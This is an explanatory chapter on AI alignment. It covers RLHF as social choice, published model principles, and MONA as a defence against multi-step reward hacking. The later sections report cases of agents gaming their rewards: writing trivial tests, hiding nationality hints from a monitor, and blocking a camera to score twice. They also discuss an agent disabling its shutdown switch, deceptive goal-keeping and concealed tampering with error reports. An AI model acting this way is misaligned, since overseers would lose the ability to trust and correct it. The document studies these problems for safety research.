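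Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores, provided it can give each response any score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

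| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to B. The reason lies in how training fits the scores. Training stops improving the fit when, for every answer y,

$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z P(y \text{ beats } z)$$

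The left side adds up the win rates the reward model predicts for y against each alternative z, and the right side adds up the actual win rates. Raising an answer's reward always raises its predicted win rates, so the answer with the higher average win rate must get the higher reward. In the example, the rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. Matching each answer's average win rate makes the model predict that 42 per cent of people prefer A to B, when 60 per cent do.

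The next stage of training can make the chatbot give B almost every time, even though B's lead is small. If the chatbot originally gave each answer a third of the time, a mild push towards higher rewards makes it give B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. With a push ten times as strong, it gives B 95 per cent of the time and A about 5 per cent. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing "preference collapse".

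Choosing B can be defended, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 per cent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda's rule favours answers that many people find acceptable, and that critics think it rewards blandness. But the training method put broad acceptability ahead of majority support without the developer deciding that it should.

Some steps that seem technical can also change the winner. Many developers simplify their data by recording only the majority's preference in each pair. A then wins both of its comparisons and gets the highest reward. The winner can also depend on how many versions of an answer the developer samples. With four equally good paraphrases of A alongside B and C, each version of A outscores B by 0.54 to 0.52, because B now faces A more often. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, though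 someone still has to define how similar two responses must be to count as duplicates.

Real reward models can't score every response independently, so they infer scores from features that responses share. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such a model can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first, because fitting all the other comparisons distorts how the model scores the shared features. This violates the Pareto principle, which almost any voting rule would respect. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

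### What comparisons hide

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Here are two ways the voters in the example might feel, with utilities from 0 to 1:

| | 60% group: A, B, C | 40% group: A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Second case | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

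If people always pick the answer they prefer, both cases produce the same comparisons, so no method that uses only those comparisons can determine whether A or B is better on average.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility this can lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average utility, while one with a distortion of 2 might achieve only half of it. In the second case above, choosing B gives a ratio of 2.

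People do not always pick the answer they value more, and how often they do can show how strong their preference is. Gölz and colleagues assume that someone who values X at u(X) and Y at u(Y) picks X with probability σ(β(u(X) − u(Y))), where β measures how reliably people pick what they value more. At β = 5, a person picks the answer they value more 99 per cent of the time when one answer is worth 1 to them and the other 0, but only 55 per cent of the time when the difference is 0.044. A developer could therefore work out how strongly one person felt from many of their comparisons, but strong and weak preferences are hard to tell apart when many people give only one comparison each.

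For example, suppose 10 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 90 per cent value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.044. At β = 5, every pair of answers then splits the population evenly, so the comparisons don't reveal which answer is special. The special answer is worth 0.1 on average, and each of the others about 0.04. If there are many answers, a method that has only these comparisons to go on must guess, so it will nearly always miss the special answer and get only about 40 per cent of the possible welfare.

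Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This minimum is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. It rises with β because people who almost always pick their favourite reveal less about how much they care. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum. Training normally also limits how much the chatbot may change from its original behaviour. With that limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β or, with some ways of choosing which answers to compare, be unbounded.

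These are worst cases, in which people's preferences take whatever form does the most damage. Halpern and colleagues accept that standard training has worked well on tasks where people largely agree, and point out that developers could collect more informative data. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to reveal the mix of preferences in a population, and the time someone takes to choose may indicate how strongly they feel.

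In the lung exercise, people rated the strength of their preferences from 1 to 9. This captures information that ordinary comparisons miss, but it gives people a reason to exaggerate. A patient who thinks urgency is slightly more important than distance gets more influence by answering 9 than 3. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. One is to hold a separate vote on each choice the system will face, ignoring strength of feeling. Another is to pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences. Neither rule uses the information about intensity that a planner would need to maximise total welfare.

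### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest possible distortion without requiring more data. It treats training as a game between two policies, rather than compressing the comparisons into one score per answer. Each policy is trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's, and the goal is a policy that no rival would beat on average.

If one answer beats every other by a majority, the policy always gives that answer, which in the example is A. If the majorities form a cycle, as they did among the three group members with different discount factors, the policy mixes the answers. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, it gives each answer a third of the time.

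Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning matches the lower bound, even when training must keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour. Nash learning's worst mistakes are smaller than RLHF's, but it doesn't do better in every case. In the first row of the table of utilities, it picks A and gets an average of 0.60, while RLHF picks B and gets 0.94. In the second row, Nash learning gets 0.92 and RLHF gets 0.46.

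It also does not protect minorities. The 40 per cent who put A last would get A every time. Gölz and colleagues' guarantee covers the average for the whole population, which can stay high while a group does very badly.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the guarantee to groups. Their method, GLHF, can give users different answers depending on which groups they belong to. The developer names the groups in advance, and they can overlap, so one user might count as a teacher, a Spanish speaker and a beginner. GLHF keeps one set of answer probabilities per group, blends the sets for each user's groups, and updates them all from that user's single comparison. This avoids training a separate policy for every combination of groups, which would soon become impractical because ten groups can form 1,024 combinations.

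Nash learning guarantees the population as a whole a certain share of its best possible result. With enough data, every group gets at least that same share of its own best result. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. Groups whose members agree can do much better than the guarantee. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means it gets close to its own best result.

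Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under Nash learning, so that group got about 93 per cent of its best possible result instead of 78 per cent. Both distortions are well below the theoretical worst cases, but choosing among four coffees is much easier than training a chatbot.

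Giving people different answers works for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else, but it can't settle where to put the villages' water pump or who gets a pair of lungs. The developer also has to decide which groups to name, and an unnamed group gets no guarantee of its own.

### Written principles

AI companies also publish documents on how their models should treat different parties. These documents mostly set out whose instructions take priority, which is a different question from how much each person's welfare counts.

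The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists three kinds of "principals", whose instructions the model should take into account. They are Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products with the model) and users. The model should generally trust them in that order, but not strictly. An operator that runs a cookery site can tell the model to discuss only food but can't turn it against the site's users. Other people affected by a conversation are not principals. If Claude negotiates a price for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the seller but isn't supposed to represent the seller's interests.

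OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions published in late 2025, sets out a chain of command. OpenAI's most basic rules come first, followed by its other system-level instructions, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally defaults that anyone above can change. A developer is what Anthropic calls an operator. Instructions in a web page or email that the model reads have no authority. Third parties get protection mainly from the basic rules, which forbid serious harm whatever a developer or user wants.

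For instructions, the chain of command resembles the priority orderings described earlier, since a lower level normally counts only where the levels above leave room. This makes it unnecessary to decide how many users' wishes equal one developer's. But when neither rules nor instructions cover the trade-off, the model has to judge for itself how to weigh a small benefit to a user against a small harm to a stranger.

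Both documents also address conflicts between what a user asks for now and what is good for her later. Anthropic's constitution tells the model to care about users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic, and to accept reliance that a user would endorse on reflection. For example, the model can just write a program for someone who wants a working one, but an explanation may be better for someone who has said she wants to learn programming. The Model Spec tells the model to point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's broader aims, but to leave the decision to her. Neither document specifies a discount factor or how large a later benefit must be to justify an unwelcome answer now. In practice, both give the user's considered view of her own interests more authority than the model's.

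Writing down a principle doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic when an April 2025 update led GPT-4o to flatter users. This lapse shows that a training signal can override a published principle, though one case can't show how often models break the rules.

Written principles do not avoid the problem of combining preferences either. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution results from choosing among people's conflicting principles, and that someone must still use discretion when those principles clash. Developers commonly train a model on principles by having another model compare responses according to them. If a developer fits a reward model to those comparisons, the principles go through the same Borda-style averaging as people's votes. The document then shows what the company intended, but the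 model may have learned different weights.

### The people nobody asks

Most of the people a decision affects have no part in any of these methods. The lung exercise included patients and their relatives but couldn't include people who will need lungs in ten years. Developers collect comparisons from users and from people they hire, so someone who loses a job interview because of a chatbot's summary doesn't get to rate it. Written principles may protect such people, but companies decide what those principles say.

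LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that asking whether an AI system is aligned makes sense only if we also ask for whom. He gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected by the system are least able to correct it. A reward model that learned more accurately what the police wanted wouldn't help them. LaCroix concludes that affected people need institutions through which they can challenge a system's objectives.

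A planner who can't ask people may still be able to represent their interests with a number. The potentials in kidney exchange do this for patients who haven't arrived yet, by lowering the score of any match that uses a donor they may need. This works well because later patients want the same thing as present ones, and planners can roughly predict from past records who will arrive. A social discount rate is a cruder proxy for the interests of later generations, because it sets how much a later benefit counts without specifying what later people will consider a benefit.

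Another option is to limit how much harm a decision may do to anyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer can choose welfare weights openly and then maximise total welfare subject to a cap on the harm to each person or group. Suppose one policy gives nine users 5 units of welfare each and takes 20 from a neighbour, while another gives the users 2 each and takes 1 from the neighbour. The totals are 25 and 17, so a developer who only maximised the total would pick the first. If no one may lose more than 5, the developer has to pick the second. The neighbour doesn't need a vote, but the developer needs to know that the neighbour exists and what would harm them. The method also assumes that the preferences of everyone it protects are known.

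Some governments ask people to represent future generations. A 2015 law in Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and recommend changes but can't veto them. The Japanese town of Yahaba has asked some residents to take part in planning discussions as if they were living there decades from now. These representatives can raise questions that nobody else has a reason to ask. But future people can't dismiss a representative who gets their interests wrong, and residents who imagine life in 2060 are still influenced by the opinions they hold today.

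A developer could also ask a language model to play the absent party, much as Liang and colleagues simulated shoppers. The researchers were able to test their method on 200 real people, and a developer could do the same for neighbours or job applicants who can be found and asked. Nobody can run that test for people who aren't born yet. A model's account of what they would want reflects training data written by people alive now or in the past.

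People who will be affected within a few years can have a say later if today's decision expires soon enough. OPTN's emergency change lapses 12 months after taking effect unless the board adopts it after public comment, so patients who joined the waiting list after the vote can comment on the weights before they become permanent. An expiry date on a chatbot's principles would give new users a similar opportunity. It would help people less if they are harmed irreversibly before the review or born long after it.

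## Is a far-sighted AI safer than a short-sighted one?

A far-sighted AI could take account of harms that appear too late for anyone to object. But an AI that values distant rewards has more reason to stay running until it can collect them, which can mean gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it works, and its operators will switch it off after the current step. It can work now and get 1, or spend the step disabling the switch, which earns nothing, and then work for ever. If its discount factor is γ, disabling the switch is worth γ/(1 − γ), which is 0 at γ = 0 and 99 at γ = 0.99. The agent prefers to disable the switch if γ is above 0.5. It doesn't need a goal of surviving to prefer this, because it can't collect any reward once it is off.

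### Power-seeking and the discount factor

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how far this depends on the particular reward. They treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it by averaging over possible reward functions R:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here V*(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from state s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, and the fraction converts the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two others has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such random numbers averages 2/3.

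A simple fork shows what γ does. An agent can shut down, or it can move to a hub and from there to one of n places, where it stays. Every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. The chance that shutting down is the best choice is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \gamma\left(\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

| Places to go | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 38% | 28% | 25% |
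| 9 | 50% | 30% | 14% | 10% |
| 99 | 50% | 26% | 6% | 1% |

A fully myopic agent compares the shutdown state only with the hub, so it is as likely to prefer one as the other, while a patient agent compares shutdown with the best outcome it could reach by staying on.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and count the ways its rewards can be rearranged among the states, so their theorems don't depend on rewards being random. If an agent can end in shutdown or in one of three other states, and the final rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements, and shutdown gets the 4 in only six of them. They prove that when an agent maximises average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1, most arrangements make it optimal to avoid any given final state, including shutdown. They only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would also accumulate resources at other people's expense.

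Even in theory, a low γ doesn't always stop an AI from keeping its options open. Turner and colleagues show that if one action offers an exact copy of another's options plus some useful extra ones, keeping the extra options open tends to be optimal at any γ between 0 and 1.

These theorems are harder to apply to trained models because they cover optimal policies in finite problems where the agent sees the whole state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal. Counting arrangements also treats every reward function as equally likely, while designers choose theirs deliberately and could reward an agent for accepting shutdown. Training reinforces behaviour that earned reward in the past, which may give a model useful habits without making it search for whatever would earn the most. The theorems are a reason to expect trouble if training produces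 capable, patient reward-maximisers, but they don't show that it does.

### Restricting long-term planners

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues used this kind of argument to propose that governments should stop developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Their main reason was that nobody could test such an agent both safely and informatively. If the agent recognised the test, it might behave well until it had a real chance to escape control, and a test that gave it that chance would be dangerous.

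The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that short-horizon systems could provide most of the benefits of AI even if long-horizon systems were banned. They reasoned that the world is too chaotic for anyone to forecast well over long periods, so extra intelligence helps less with a ten-year strategy than with a task that gives quick feedback. People could make the long-term decisions and use AI for the shorter tasks involved. Company leaders already work this way when they pursue long-term profits by asking engineers to make a website load faster.

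This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that planners with inaccurate models do better with shorter horizons. But a company that gives an AI system a narrow target may achieve that target and little else, as with platforms that maximise viewing time. Competition also pushes developers towards longer horizons. If running an agent's code and rewarding the result produces better software than judging the code without running it, a company that refuses to reward results may lose customers to one that does.

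A ban would also need a definition of long-term planning. METR's time horizons wouldn't provide one, because they don't measure how far ahead an agent plans.

### Two horizons

A developer chooses how far ahead training optimises the agent's actions and how far ahead the evaluator looks when judging them. These two choices are easy to confuse.

| | Evaluator judges the immediate result | Evaluator judges where the action leads |
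|---|---|---|
| Training optimises one action | Recommender trained on clicks | MONA |
| Training optimises a whole sequence | Game agent rewarded for each piece it captures | Agent rewarded for a project's long-term success |

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) makes the agent short-sighted and its evaluator far-sighted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Single-step reward hacking needs only one bad action.

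MONA training works like this:

1. The agent takes an action and receives the immediate reward for it, r^I.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, predicts how much the action will help with the rest of the task. This prediction becomes an approval reward, r^A.
3. Training adjusts that action using only the sum of the two. Rewards from later steps never flow back to it.

For the first action, the two methods maximise

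$$\text{Ordinary: } r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_1 + r^A_1$$

This resembles Bellman's one-step rule, with the overseer's prediction in place of the value of the next state. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the prediction is perfect, MONA finds the optimal policy. If the prediction instead reflects what an expert could achieve from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

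They also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of its current action. In a blog post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they want agents whose long-term strategies people can predict, even when people couldn't tell that something had gone wrong.

### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. This judgment counted for a tenth as much as passing the tests.

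Suppose an agent earns 0.09 for writing correct tests, whether they are thorough or trivial. Its code then passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones, which earns it another 0.6 or 1. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.09 rather than 0.69. MONA gives the test-writing step 0.09 either way, so the agent gains nothing by writing easier tests.

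After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was cheating in this way. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the reward used in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a "bad programmer". Without that instruction, it was too good at these problems to improve.

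In the second test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The applications were invented so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income minus expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

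MONA reached roughly this limit, and ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinarily trained agent had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, and to use these hints when deciding. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never detected this. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score barely changed.

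The researchers suspect that the model's earlier safety training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality openly, so the monitor may not have taught the agent to hide its reasoning. In one run, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still used hints.

The third test was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could first block the camera with a box, then push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. The agent cheated this way more often as the researchers lengthened its horizon. When they used MONA to train an agent that always cheated, it learned to stop.

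Agents don't always learn such strategies under ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues built another test in which two agents could earn more by taking turns to win auctions at low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried colluding but ended up bidding against each other, as they did under MONA.

More recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking in realistic work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical multi-step tasks that require tools. R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning, hacked its rewards substantially more often. This result supports the concern behind MONA more than its proposed remedy, because the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a longer horizon.

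### What the overseer may look at

MONA depends on the overseer predicting results instead of observing them. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan test in which a separate, fixed copy of the model made the decision, and approval of the agent's summary depended on whether that decision was correct. The agent soon learned to give the other model hints about nationality. The agent's training was still myopic, but the approval now carried information about which hints worked.

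They rank ways of constructing approval from safest to least safe. An overseer can reward actions that would help with a plan she could carry out herself, which is very safe but restrictive. She can also reward actions she expects to help the agent, which allows more strategies. If she uses a prediction market, traders may foresee that a hack will score well without telling her it is a hack. Basing approval on simulated outcomes is riskier still, and basing it on the real final outcome turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

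This conflicts with training on simulated outcomes, which is how Liang and colleagues trained their shopping chatbots. Simulation helps when the danger is a single misleading answer, but over many steps it can reward an agent for arranging an outcome that only looks good. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep basing feedback on the overseer's predictions and address misleading answers in other ways, such as giving human evaluators better tools.

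A real overseer's predictions will be imperfect. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval in the grid test with one learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour and the chance that it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the difference. The first two columns below come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and the third is Heath's best run:

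| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

Cheating didn't return with the learned overseer, but the agent rarely managed to do anything, so it had little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once, so we can't tell whether longer training would have produced a competent agent or a cheating one. The classifiers also needed examples of cheating to learn from, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise cheating.

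### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent can't learn a brilliant strategy if the overseer doesn't see why its first step is good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert observers took it for a mistake and only later understood how good it was, so an overseer would probably have rated it poorly.

In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, that would be a pure loss. But when the reward is unreliable, the overseer can't tell whether a baffling move that scores well is a discovery or a hack. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend MONA where the reward is unreliable and people can't check the agent's steps well enough to trust them. They advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still mostly detect and correct reward hacking in those systems. Agents complete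 much longer tasks now, so that advice needs reconsidering.

A developer can compromise by optimising over a few steps and using approval to account for later effects. In the grid test, a moderately longer horizon made up for inaccurate approval without causing cheating. When blocking the camera required more boxes, and so more steps, an even longer horizon was safe. The longest safe horizon depends on how many steps the shortest hack takes, which a developer won't know outside a toy problem.

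Each step also has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, because MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a step. If a single step covers writing a whole program, for example, the agent can copy the expected answers from the tests into the code.

### How long-term goals could return

Training with a short horizon removes one incentive to pursue long-term goals, but a model could still acquire such goals without being rewarded for long-term planning. A language model has learned from text by people who plan years ahead, and it may imitate their ambitions. A goal with no end date may also be simpler to learn than one with a deadline. Both possibilities are speculative.

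Selection between models is a more concrete way for short-sighted training to produce far-sighted agents. Suppose a company trains 100 shop-managing agents on each day's profit. Most earn 10 a day. A few happen to spend money on advertising, so they earn 8 a day for ten days and 13 a day after that. Daily training penalises the advertisers at first. But if the company compares total profits after 50 days and copies the best agents, it will copy the advertisers, which have earned 600 each while the others have earned 500. Developers do something similar whenever they try several training methods and keep the one whose models perform best over time. In small experiments, David Krueger and colleagues (2020) found that adding an outer selection loop of this kind could make otherwise myopic learners act for later rewards.

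Training on an overseer's approval can also teach a model foresight. If the overseer rewards code that she expects to attract users next year, the model can earn more approval by forecasting next year's users itself. This is partly the intention in MONA, where the agent is supposed to learn to make useful plans. The risk is that the agent also adopts attracting users as its own goal, and after training pursues that goal in ways the overseer didn't foresee.

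The most worrying risk from far-sightedness is deception. If a model picks up a wrong goal that covers only the current episode, it pursues that goal openly, scores badly, and training corrects it. If the goal extends to the distant future, the model may do what its trainers want for now, so that they leave its goal alone. It then scores better than the openly misaligned model, so training could favour it. Whether this would happen, or training would simply correct the goal, is an open question.

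Developers could also lengthen an AI's horizon while trying to fix a problem. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for how well its software runs in the first hour, and the agent learns to delete error reports. The company discovers this six months later, labels those episodes as bad and trains the agent on them. The agent may learn not to tamper with reports, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that would be discovered within six months. In the second case, the training rewards it for planning that far ahead. If 95 of 100 versions of the agent tamper carelessly and the other five wait until they can do so undetected, this correction removes only the careless ones.

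A company has good reason to look for hidden faults, since bad software eventually costs it money, and agents that haven't practised hiding their tampering will probably leave evidence of it. But the easiest response to that evidence is to train the agent until the tampering is no longer visible. A safer response is to use the discovery to teach overseers what tampering looks like, and to keep rewarding the agent only for what they can foresee. Even that lets some information about outcomes influence the overseers' approval, so the company would still need to test new versions for tampering and keep the results out of their training.
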